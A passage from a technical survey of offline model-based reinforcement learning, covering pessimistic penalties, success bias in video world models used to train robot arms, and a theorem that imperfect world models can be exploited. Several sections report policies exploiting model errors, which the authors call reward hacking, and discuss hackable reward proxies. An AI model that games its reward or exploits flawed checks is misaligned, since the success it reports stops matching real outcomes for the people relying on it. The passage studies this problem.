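|---|---|---|
| Five predictions | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Average prediction | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty u | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Penalised prediction, λ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Without a penalty, the agent chooses the high dose, for which the model predicts 0.75, but receives 0.30. With λ = 1, or any λ above about 0.7, it chooses the standard dose. MOReL's practical test uses the largest gap between any two networks' predictions, which is 0.04 for the standard dose and 0.55 for the high dose. With a threshold of 0.1, the high dose leads to HALT.

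But the three patients and the five predictions could have been the same even if the high dose were truly worth 0.90. The agent would then have made the same choice, and the penalty would have reduced the value of each patient's treatment by 0.30.

### What the penalties guarantee

MOPO's guarantee assumes that u is never smaller than the model's true error for any state-action pair. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and error is measured in total variation, as in the simulation lemma, one step's error can change the predicted return by at most γu/(1−γ). Yu and colleagues therefore set λ to γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so u = 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum reward for one step.

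With this λ, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its real return. For any policy π, the policy that MOPO finds then has a real return of at least

real return of π − 2λε(π),

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The 2 arises because the model may underrate π by as much as λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again.

MOPO's guarantee improves on the simulation lemma, in which an error anywhere could mislead the agent, because only model errors along the path of a good policy matter. The model should be accurate along the path of the behaviour policy, so MOPO should do at least about as well as the people or programs that produced the data.

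MOReL's guarantee assumes that the model's error is at most α wherever the agent treats the model as known. With rewards between −1 and 1, exact planning and known starting states, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most

4γα/(1−γ)² + 2E[γᵀ]/(1−γ),

where T is the step at which the best policy first does something unknown, and E denotes the average. More data shrink the first term. The second is a share E[γᵀ] of the whole range of possible returns. At γ = 0.99, this share is 37 percent if the best policy leaves the known region after 100 steps, and 0.7 percent if it does so after 500.

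Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much better. The loss comes from the missing data rather than from pessimism. But this result concerns the hardest problems, and a less cautious agent may do better on easier ones.

In practice, neither method's uncertainty estimate meets its assumption. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in its ensemble, although Chua and colleagues had warned that these values are arbitrary away from the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no guarantee, and they choose λ by hand. MOReL uses the disagreement among four networks, which misses any error that all four share.

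### Results on the benchmark

D4RL, the standard benchmark, includes datasets from three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each robot has four datasets, one each from a random policy, a partly trained ("medium") policy, the training history of such a policy, and a mixture of medium and expert data. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. The table gives averages over the 12 datasets, calculated from results reported by Yu and colleagues and by Kidambi and colleagues.

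| Method | Learned model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 4 |
| MBPO, no penalty | yes | 24 |
| Imitation of the data | no | 25 |
| MOPO | yes | 37 |
| CQL, which lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions | no | 55 |
| MOReL | yes | 64 |

A model without a penalty did much better than SAC but no better than copying the recorded actions. Kidambi and colleagues also ran their method without pessimism, and on all three robots the real return could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the model. With pessimism, the real return rose steadily, and the predicted return never went far above it.

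Differences in tuning or in the version of the data may partly explain the gap between MOPO and MOReL. In a later comparison on the second release of the datasets, Ni and colleagues report an average of 70 for MOPO.

MOPO succeeded most clearly when the goal changed after the data was collected. Yu and colleagues took data from a HalfCheetah that had learned to run, then rewarded the agent for jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO reached 4,017, MBPO 2,971, and the best model-free offline method 1,070. Reusing a model for a new task, as in Sutton's maze when the goal moves, can therefore work without new data.

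MOPO performed worst on data where its guarantee should have prevented poor results. On the Hopper dataset that mixes medium and expert play, imitation scored 112 and MOPO scored 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance when the data contain it. The guarantee assumes that the uncertainty estimate is good and that training finds the best policy in the penalised model. A failure of either assumption could explain these results.

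### Failure with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the second explanation by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. This removed the model's errors and made the penalties zero, so performance should have improved. The table compares MOBILE, a successor to MOPO, with their method, RAVL. Each score is an average over three datasets.

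| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

MOBILE's performance collapsed on two of the three robots. Model error cannot be the cause, so Sims and colleagues looked at how these methods cut rollouts short.

For example, an agent might learn to move along a corridor of numbered cells from a dataset that covers only cells 1 to 10. It simulates five-step rollouts from recorded cells and moves at most one cell per step, so it can reach cell 15 only on the last step of a rollout that starts in cell 10. The critic learns the value of cell 14 from the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is cell 15. But no simulated step starts in cell 15, so training never corrects the critic's value for that cell. If that value is too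 high, the error spreads back to cell 14, then to cell 13, and the policy learns to move toward cell 15.

Sims and colleagues call states edge-of-reach when an agent relies on their values but doesn't update them. Van Hasselt and colleagues had described the same fault in Atari.

Two further results support this explanation. Without a penalty, the critic's estimates on D4RL rose past 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the model predicted rewards between 2 and 5, close to the true ones. In a simple navigation task with a perfect model, supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 percent of the states used in training, solved the problem.

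RAVL removes the uncertainty penalty on the model and trains an ensemble of critics, usually 10, using their lowest estimate as the target. The critics' estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest one reduces the values there. REDQ used a similar method to reduce the overestimation of actions on the walking robots.

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked mainly by accident, because a model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. The evidence for this part of their argument is weaker. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was between 0.27 and 0.49. The models on D4RL are also very accurate over short rollouts, so a policy has little model error to exploit. On harder tasks with camera images, RAVL did better with a penalty for model uncertainty.

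They count MOReL among the methods that fail, but the finding may apply less to its original version. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL's designers claimed that it did not need severely shortened rollouts. The value of the HALT state is also known exactly, so a rollout that ends there does not need a critic to estimate the value of its final state.

### The case against pessimism

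The high dose in the worked example could have been the better treatment, but a pessimistic agent would never have found out. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays that machine forever, whatever the second one pays.

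A Bayesian alternative is to keep many models that fit the data and train one policy to do well on average across them. The policy has a memory, so the agent can work out which model is right once it starts to act. Suppose one slot machine pays out half the time and a second either always or never pays. Over 100 plays, an agent that tries the second machine 10 times loses 5 payouts on average if that machine never pays, but gains 50 on average by staying with it if it always pays.

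To apply this idea to robots, Ni and colleagues needed something other than a penalty to keep the critic from overrating actions. Their method, NEUBAY, uses very long rollouts instead. A longer rollout includes more predicted rewards and gives less weight to the critic's estimate at its end. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95 percent after 5 steps and 8 percent after 256.

Long rollouts bring back compounding error, which NEUBAY limits in two ways. It normalises the signals inside each network so that predicted states cannot grow explosively. It also ends a rollout when the predictions of its 100 networks differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalise the state where the rollout ends. Rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that rollouts ended much sooner, the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets fell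 from 80 to 23, and the critic severely overestimated values.

Overall, NEUBAY did slightly worse than the best pessimistic methods. It averaged 80.1 on those datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best of them, and 28.8 compared with 64.9 on a set of mazes. Its results depended on the data:

- On poor data, it was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets.
- On data of medium quality with moderate coverage, it was among the best on 5 of 7.
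- On data of medium quality with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on Hopper's medium dataset from 54 to 106, but heavy penalties clearly hurt performance on most of the poor datasets.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also drops the penalty, arguing that it stops the agent from using what the model has learned about situations missing from the dataset. By contrast, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends simulated rollouts when they reach unfamiliar regions and assigns zero value to everything after that point, much as MOReL does.

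The argument against pessimism is weakest in the fields that most need offline learning. The Bayesian agent does well because it can experiment after deployment, but in a hospital that means trying the high dose on a patient. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety matters. They also chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which they describe as common practice on these benchmarks. A hospital could not test policies this way, so published scores probably overstate what any of these methods would achieve from records alone.

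### Real trials near familiar ground

If the agent can make some real trials, pessimism also limits what it learns from them, because a cautious policy stays where the model is already accurate and collects little data that could improve the model elsewhere. The agent may then not have learned how to recover when a gust of wind or a delayed command pushes it off course.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this with RECON, a method for learning from expert demonstrations. RECON has no task reward. A separate network gives each move a score D for how closely it resembles the expert's, and the agent trains two policies inside one world model:

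- The main policy maximises D − 10U, where U is the disagreement among an ensemble of models. This is MOPO's penalty applied to imitation.
- The explorer maximises D + 10UG, where G is a number between 0 and 1 that measures whether the main policy could recover.

To compute G, the agent takes the last state of an imagined explorer rollout, runs the main policy from there for five more imagined steps, and checks whether its behaviour becomes expert-like again. The explorer therefore looks for states that the model predicts poorly but that the main policy can probably recover from. In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer acts in 15 bursts of 10 steps and the main policy acts for the rest. After training, only the main policy remains.

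Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, which has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. With equal numbers of real steps, RECON raised the success rate from 41 to 100 percent in a navigation task called PointMaze. In closing a faucet with a simulated robot arm, it raised success from 30 to 70 percent, and from 5 to 85 percent when commands arrived late. A few results were worse with RECON, as success fell from 75 to 70 percent in pressing a handle and from 10 to 4 percent in hammering under sudden disturbances. Each figure is an average over only three training runs.

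When the explorer sought only uncertainty, without the measure of recovery, early learning was often as good, but later performance declined, most clearly in PointMaze and a simulated walking task. Without that measure, the explorer spent more of its trials in places that had little to do with the task.

However, RECON estimates the chance of recovery with the same world model it is training. Its exploration targets states where that model is uncertain, so some of the predicted recoveries will be wrong. A failed recovery wastes only a few steps in a simulator, but it could break a physical robot.

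## Robots and language agents trained inside generative models

Training inside a video model of Minecraft allowed Dreamer 4 to improve on the human demonstrations it had learned from. In 2026, several groups tried a similar method with physical robot arms, because someone has to put the objects back after every real attempt.

### Practising in generated video

The usual set-up combines three neural networks:

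- The policy is a vision-language-action model. It takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", and outputs the next few movements of the arm. Most of the studies below start from OpenVLA-OFT, which has learned to imitate recorded demonstrations.
- The world model is a video generator. It takes the latest frames and the planned movements, and generates the frames that should follow.
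- The judge receives the generated video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

The policy receives the generated frames as if they came from a camera and chooses its next movements until the rollout ends. To practise a new task, it needs only a photograph of the scene and an instruction, so engineers don't have to build a physics simulation or write a reward function.

Most of these studies train the policy by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model-free method that is also common for language models. From one starting image, the agent generates a group of rollouts, often eight. The judge gives each rollout a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the agent computes

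A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes the movements in rollouts with a positive A more likely and those in rollouts with a negative A less likely. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, A is 1.62 for each success and −0.54 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group has no effect on the policy.

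This calculation makes false successes harmful. Suppose all eight attempts would fail in reality, but the generated video shows one of them succeeding. The group should have had no effect, but the failed attempt that looks successful gets an A of 2.47. This is higher than the A of a true success in the previous example because GRPO gives more weight to rarer successes.

### World-Gymnast on a real arm

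In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way for the WidowX robot arm. Their 600-million-parameter world model had learned from recordings of many different robots, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was the judge. Practice took one to two days on four graphics processors and required no new robot trials. They then tested the policy on a real arm, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks it had not practised.

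The table gives real success rates in percent. The second column shows the policy before practice. The third shows the same policy after it also learned to imitate imagined rollouts that the judge marked as successes. The fourth shows a policy that practised in SIMPLER, a software simulator built to resemble this kind of robot.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation of imagined successes | Software simulator | World-Gymnast |
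|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Eggplant into the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |
| Average | 28.5 | 29.3 | 45.0 | 67.5 |

The paper's headline claim of an 18-fold improvement over imitation comes from the blue sink, where imitation succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts (4 percent), so the ratio is very uncertain. The average success rate over the four tasks rose 2.4-fold. Compared with training in the software simulator, the gain was about twofold on the two eggplant tasks and 1.5-fold on average, but the simulator-trained policy was better at closing the drawer.

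The simulator-trained policy had practised on digital copies of the test scenes, an advantage that World-Gymnast lacked. But the two policies also had different rewards, which may have affected the result. Sharma and colleagues gave partial credit in the simulator because the imitation policy seldom completed a task there. They did not train a policy by trial and error on the real arm, so the number of real trials saved is unknown.

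Sharma and colleagues measured some of the reported gains only in the video model, not on the robot. In that model, the policy's success rate rose from 74 to 78 percent when it also practised with distracting objects in the scene, and to 81 percent with newly written instructions.

They also let the policy practise closing the drawer in the test scene, starting from a photograph of that scene. Its success rate at this task on the real arm rose from 62 to 100 percent, but it generally became worse at the other tasks.

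### Why failed grasps succeed on screen

People who record demonstrations for imitation learning usually discard the failures. A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict success even for actions that fail, which is called success bias. For example, a video generator may show a gripper closing beside a cup and then lifting the cup anyway.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *World Models Dream of Success* that explains why fitting the data better need not remove the bias. If the data contain only one action for each starting scene, a model can ignore the action and still fit the data as well as any model that uses it, because it can assume the action that the demonstrator took in that scene.

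The data rule out this shortcut only if the same scene appears with different actions and different outcomes. If one recorded action lifts the cup and another misses it, a predictor that ignores the action can at best give success a probability of one half. The proof shows that the training data of real video generators allow the shortcut, but not that the generators take it.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version, in which the action influences the video, but too little. It treats the probability of a video as proportional to how likely the video is given the starting scene, multiplied by how well it fits the action. If 95 percent of the training videos that start from a similar scene end in success, the odds of success are 19 to 1 before the action is considered. If a loose grip multiplies the model's odds of failure by five, the odds of success fall to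 19 to 5, and 79 percent of its videos still show a success.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing generators often show the robot succeeding when a small error in the arm's movement would make it miss the object. These small errors matter more in practice than wild movements do, because a robot policy trained by imitation makes many of them.

### Measurements of the bias

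To measure success bias, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They changed the arm's movements partway through and ran the altered sequences to see which failed. They tested Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses actions and predicts their outcome as a value between 0 and 1. On one group of tasks, it gave 79 percent of 484 failures a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for the corresponding successes, so the network hardly distinguished them. More training on the official data made no difference.

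They also tested Ctrl-World, a video generator, on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and move it. For 65 of 71 failed attempts, the predicted images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure exaggerates the bias somewhat. In a smaller test with 15 failures, 13 of the generated videos qualified as successes by this measure, while human raters counted 8.

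Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations on six kinds of faulty action, such as releasing an object too early. Automated judges, which agreed with human experts in over 85 percent of test cases, checked whether the generated video preserved the failure. Nine of the 12 configurations preserved fewer than half of the failures. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
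|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14 | 48.7 |
| The same, after more training on one robot | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18 | 12.8 |
| The same, after more training on one robot | 92 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100 | 35.9 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58 | 87.2 |

The DreamDojo models learned to complete normal tasks from the extra training, which used mostly successful recordings, but the smaller model then preserved fewer than half as many failures as before. The larger model preserved few failures even without the extra training, so scale did not help here. Wan 2.1 has the best score for preserving failures, but Yang and colleagues warn that its videos may be too poor to show a recognisable success.

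### How the bias flattens differences between policies

The effect on a comparison of policies can be calculated. Let p be a policy's real success rate, and suppose the model turns a share b of its failures into successes while predicting its successes correctly. The success rate in the model is then

p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − b)p.

The bias raises a weak policy's apparent success rate more than a strong one's because the weak policy has more failures that can be miscounted as successes. If 80 percent of failures are miscounted (b = 0.8), policies with real success rates of 20 and 60 percent appear to succeed 84 and 92 percent of the time. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, and detecting it takes about 13 times as many rollouts.

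In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for four policies on three simulated two-armed tasks, each at two difficulty levels. They gave the policies' recorded actions to a world model and compared the success rates in its videos with the true ones. For a baseline model, the best-fitting line was 0.087 + 0.919p, almost exactly what the formula gives for b = 0.087. By that line, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9 percent of the time. The flattening was mild in this test, though each success rate came from only about ten rollouts.

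The formula assumes that the model turns the same share of every policy's failures into successes. If it mainly converts near misses, it can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time in reality and its failures are obvious, so the model converts only 10 percent of them. Another policy succeeds 30 percent of the time and fails narrowly, so the model converts 80 percent of its failures. The better policy then scores 55 percent in the model and the worse one 86 percent. Training in this model would reward the policy for replacing obvious failures with near misses, which is a form of model exploitation. A separate theorem sets out when such exploitation is possible.

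In World-VLA-Loop, Liu and colleagues observed a policy exploiting errors in a world model on a task where a real robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. The policy, trained in their first world model, learned to move in front of the cube because the model did not accurately predict the results of such movements. They describe this as reward hacking, though at least part of the problem was in the predicted frames.

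### Retraining the model as the policy changes

One remedy is to collect new data with the improved policy and retrain the model. DreamerV3 does this continuously, but on a robot it has to happen rarely because people must supervise each collection.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy's success rate inside a learned world model with its success rate in LIBERO, which served as the real environment. While the policy trained in a fixed model, its imagined success rate could keep rising while its real one lagged behind. Retraining the model once, on rollouts collected with the improved policy, brought the two rates closer together.

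They also tested whether the source of the new data mattered or only the amount. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, a world model trained on 1,500 rollouts of the original policy led to an average real success rate of 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 more rollouts of that policy raised the rate to 77.5 percent. Adding 1,000 rollouts of the improved policy, the one that was going to use the model, instead raised it to 82.5 percent, a gain about four times as large.

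WoVR also limits compounding error by starting some rollouts from recorded moments shortly before the policy usually fails. This technique resembles the branched rollouts in MBPO. Without this technique, WoVR's success rate fell from 82.5 to 79.7 percent.

To compare data budgets, Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 real rollouts per group of tasks and a starting policy trained on one demonstration of each task. The table shows the average real success rate over four groups.

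| Method | Use of the 2,500 real rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 40.5 |
| GRPO in the real environment | direct practice | 44.6 |
| WMPO, an earlier method | training a fixed world model | 50.9 |
| WoVR | training and then retraining a world model | 69.5 |

GRPO is a weak baseline because it needs fresh rollouts after each policy update and so makes little use of each one. Jiang and colleagues did not include a model-free method that reuses old data well, such as REDQ, so the table does not show how much real data a world model saves over the best alternative.

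In World-VLA-Loop, Liu and colleagues applied the same remedy on a real robot arm, with 30 test attempts per task. The policy for placing a cup on a plate succeeded in 13 percent of attempts after imitation, 37 percent after practice in the first world model, and 50 percent after practice in the retrained one. The cube-pushing policy's success rates at the same stages were 27, 40 and 53 percent. The retrained model more accurately predicted the movements that the first policy had exploited, and the new policy handled the cube more precisely.

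The method does not yet work for long tasks. Liu and colleagues found that their generated videos became too blurred after about 300 frames, so they left out the longest LIBERO tasks.

### Discounting rollouts that look wrong

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model unchanged and reduce the reward when a rollout looks unreliable. They train a separate network to estimate a hallucination score H between 0 and 1 for each short clip, using the generated frames, the action and earlier images. The agent then replaces the judge's reward R with

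(1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the discount. The idea resembles MOPO's penalty for uncertainty, except that a failed rollout keeps its reward of 0.

The scoring network learned from comparisons between generated clips and recordings of what happened after the same actions. On 50 clips that people had labelled, the network gave a hallucinated clip a higher score than a faithful one 94 percent of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, so a clear picture does not indicate that the prediction is right.

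The discount has a weakness because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any scaling of the rewards. If a false success is the only success in a group of eight, its A is 2.47 whether its reward is 1 or 0.8. The discount helps only when the group also contains a more believable success. For example, suppose α = 0.3 and the group contains a true success with a score of 0.1 and a false one with a score of 0.6. The discount then lowers the false success's A from 1.62 to 1.43 and raises the true one's to 1.79.

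The discount raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks modestly, from 60.9 to 63.7 percent. With the same α throughout, success rose 8 points on one group and 2.6 on another but fell 2.4 on the third, where a stronger discount worked better. The baseline was WoVR without its retraining step, so these results do not show that discounting can replace retraining. On a real G1 robot, Chen and colleagues' method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for imitation, but the three-success lead over WoVR could easily be chance.

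### Teaching the model to fail

The proof by Xu and colleagues suggests that a more direct remedy is to include several actions from the same scene in the data. Their method, CureWM, changes the movements in a successful demonstration from some point onwards and carries out the altered sequence. It then trains the world model on both the altered sequences that fail and those that still succeed.

The share of the 484 LIBERO failures to which the network gave a value above one half fell from 80 percent to between 30 and 43 percent, depending on the training run. In the main run, the chance that the network ranked a success above a failure rose from 50 to 74 percent, but the share of successes that it wrongly expected to fail also rose, from 31 to 38 percent. On the real arm, failures with success-like predictions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

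Failures from altered demonstrations were much more useful for training than ordinary failures. Xu and colleagues trained one network on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 failures that a policy produced on its own, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The average difference in value between successes and failures was 0.124 for the first network and 0.014 for the second. An altered demonstration shares its first movements with a success, so the network has to distinguish the two by the movements that made the difference. The two sets of failures also differed in other ways, such as timing, so this may not be the whole explanation.

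A low rate of false successes does not show that the network distinguishes successes from failures. On the longest LIBERO tasks, it gave a high value to only 2.5 percent of failures, but it also gave a low value to 99 percent of successes, and it ranked successes above failures no better than chance.

World-VLA-Loop uses mainly near misses as its examples of failure. Liu and colleagues collected about 50 successes and 50 near misses per task. When they left out the near misses, the share of real-robot videos that showed the correct outcome fell from 90 to 54 percent.

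DreamTrue trains a world model on altered robot actions without carrying them out on a robot, because doing so takes time and can break things. Li and colleagues alter recorded movements and have the world model generate a video of the result, without knowing what would really have happened. A second network, trained on human labels, checks the video for visible faults, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it, and the world model learns by reinforcement learning to produce fewer of them. In tests with 160 altered actions, the share of videos in which people saw a faulty interaction fell from 48 to 6 percent. The average error in the policies' predicted success rates was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline model.

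### Better prediction and better control

Xu and colleagues state that they have not shown that their better predictions improve control. Cosmos Policy completed 96.6 percent of LIBERO tasks after CureWM and 96.8 percent after the same amount of ordinary training, which left little room for improvement. Results were worse on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The network opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before training on failed grasps and in 17 of 30 afterward. Using the repaired model to choose the best of several plans also brought no clear benefit.

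Part of the loss on RoboCasa may have come from the design of Cosmos Policy, which uses one network both to predict outcomes and to choose actions. Training that network on failures can also teach it to repeat the failed movements. When Xu and colleagues excluded those movements from the action training, success at closing a double door recovered from 23 to 30 of 30 attempts, but success at opening the drawer rose only from 17 to 20.

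Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *GroundedDream* that better prediction can help when the policy is a separate network trained inside the world model. They collected successful and failed rollouts and trained a comparison network to distinguish generated rollouts from recorded ones with the same starting image and actions. This network uses a representation that emphasises how a scene changes more than its textures and lighting. They then trained the world model to reduce the difference between generated and recorded rollouts over several successive clips.

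The chance that the world model ranked a successful action sequence above a failed one rose from 71 to 85 percent. Ordinary training on pixels had stopped improving this ranking early. On four real-robot tasks, practice in the improved model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points over imitation and by 12 points over practice in the original model.

The table compares real-robot gains over imitation in percentage points. The comparison model is WMPO's in rows 1 and 2, the first-round model in rows 3 and 4, WoVR's in row 5 and the unimproved model in the last row.

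| Study and task | Comparison world model | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a Franka arm | 13.4 | 28.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a Piper arm | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Liu and colleagues (World-VLA-Loop), cup | 23.4 | 36.7 |
| Liu and colleagues (World-VLA-Loop), cube | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, two tasks on a G1 robot | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Liu and colleagues (GroundedDream), four tasks | 8.0 | 20.0 |

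Practice in the comparison model helped in every row, so a world model can be useful despite success bias. But the remedy added at least half as much again. Most of these figures come from 20 or 30 attempts per task. Absolute success was sometimes still low, reaching only 29 percent on the Piper arm, whose control is less precise.

### An imperfect judge of an imperfect model

The judge adds errors of its own, and these combine with the errors of the video. Let b be the share of real failures that the video shows as successes. Suppose the judge passes a share s of the videos that show success and a share f of those that show failure. Then the share of real failures that earn a reward is

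bs + (1 − b)f.

If b is 0.2, s is 0.95 and f is 0.05, this share is 23 percent. A perfect judge of videos would reduce it only to 20 percent, because it still could not tell that a convincing video is false.

False rewards do the most damage when the policy is weak. Suppose 10 percent of real failures and 90 percent of real successes earn a reward. If the policy succeeds 13 percent of the time, as the cup policy in World-VLA-Loop did at first, about 42 percent of the rewarded rollouts are failures. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, only about 1 percent are. Rewards are therefore least reliable on the tasks a robot most needs to practice. This may be why imitating imagined successes, an alternative tested in World-Gymnast, brought almost no gain. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a policy trained this way is more vulnerable to errors in the video model and the judge.

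General-purpose vision-language models can be poor at judging whether a generated video shows success. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on videos generated by World-VLA-Loop. Its judgments matched the real outcome in 84 percent of cases on one LIBERO task and on the real robot, but in only 58 percent on another LIBERO task. They therefore trained the world model to predict rewards from the same internal representation it uses to generate frames. Its predictions were right in 88 to 94 percent of the same cases. Learning to predict rewards also made the videos more accurate, probably because the representation had to separate successes from near misses.

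When the reward predictor is built into the world model, its errors are correlated with errors in the generated video. If the model's internal representation wrongly places the cup in the gripper, the video and the reward will both be wrong, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake. On the cube task, where the policy had exploited the model, the predicted reward was correct in only 78 percent of cases.

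DreamTrue uses a separate judge to train the world model, which adds another source of error. The judge identified faulty interactions with 83 percent accuracy on new videos. Li and colleagues warn that the judge works only from images, so when the gripper hides an object, it may approve an interaction that looks plausible but is physically wrong. Training then teaches the world model to generate more of what the judge approves.

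### Language agents

Language agents, which use websites and other software by issuing commands, can also practise in software simulated by a language model. Given the current page and the agent's command, the model predicts the next page and judges whether the agent has completed its task.

DreamGym, a system from November 2025, trains agents in a simulator. To keep its predictions close to the behaviour of real software, the simulator reasons step by step about the effect of each command and uses similar recorded interactions. Its developers reported that agents trained only on simulated interactions matched agents trained by PPO or GRPO in the real environments. They also found that starting with simulated practice reduced the real interaction needed for further training. One of their tests was WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, which is more realistic than the simulator but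 is not the live web.

Success bias can arise here too. A simulated shop might confirm an order that the real site would reject because the delivery address is incomplete, and the agent would then learn to leave addresses incomplete. With real software, a program can often check the result exactly, for instance by looking for the order in the shop's database, which a robot's camera does not allow. The simulation has no such database, and the same language model generates both the confirmation page and the reward.

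## The proof that imperfect models can be exploited

The simulation lemma limits how much return an agent can lose to model errors, but it does not show when those errors can mislead the agent about which policy is better. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that the errors can almost always mislead the agent in this way if it has enough policies to choose from.

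### A reversed ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

real return of π > real return of π′, but predicted return of π < predicted return of π′.

This definition concerns only the order in which the model ranks policies. A model that overestimates the value of every policy by 5 is inaccurate, but it still leads the agent to the best policy. A model whose predictions are off by only 0.1 can lead the agent to choose the worse of two policies if their true values differ by 0.05.

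Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, and 0 after that. On setting A it never breaks, and on setting B it breaks with a probability of 1 percent per step. The agent's model swaps the two settings. With γ = 0.99, always using A is worth 100 and always using B is worth about 50, so an agent that trains in this model learns to use B and loses about half the return. This happens even though the reward is correct and no predicted probability is off by more than 1 percentage point. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use an example with this structure to show how much harm a small error can do.

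### The same definition for rewards

The definition follows the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). That paper compares the true reward with a proxy, which is the reward the agent is trained on. The proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it leads by at least 1, and counting the kitchen can at most cancel that lead, so the owner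 never prefers the lower-scoring set.

That proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only every other day on average, scores 0.5 on the proxy, and the owner also values its work at 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, although the owner values its work at 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return.

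### The theorem

The theorem for world models has the same form. It covers environments with at least two actions and finitely many states, all of them reachable. It assumes that returns differ between policies, both in the model and in reality, and that ranking policies by return in the model does not give the same order as in reality. Under these conditions, any set of policies that contains an open subset also contains a reversed pair. An open subset is a region of policies where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region.

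Two rankings can differ without reversing any pair, because one can tie two policies that the other separates. For example, the proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom gives a robot that cleans only the kitchen the same score as one that cleans nothing. That tie is wrong, but it reverses no pair. The theorem is not circular, because it rules out such harmless differences.

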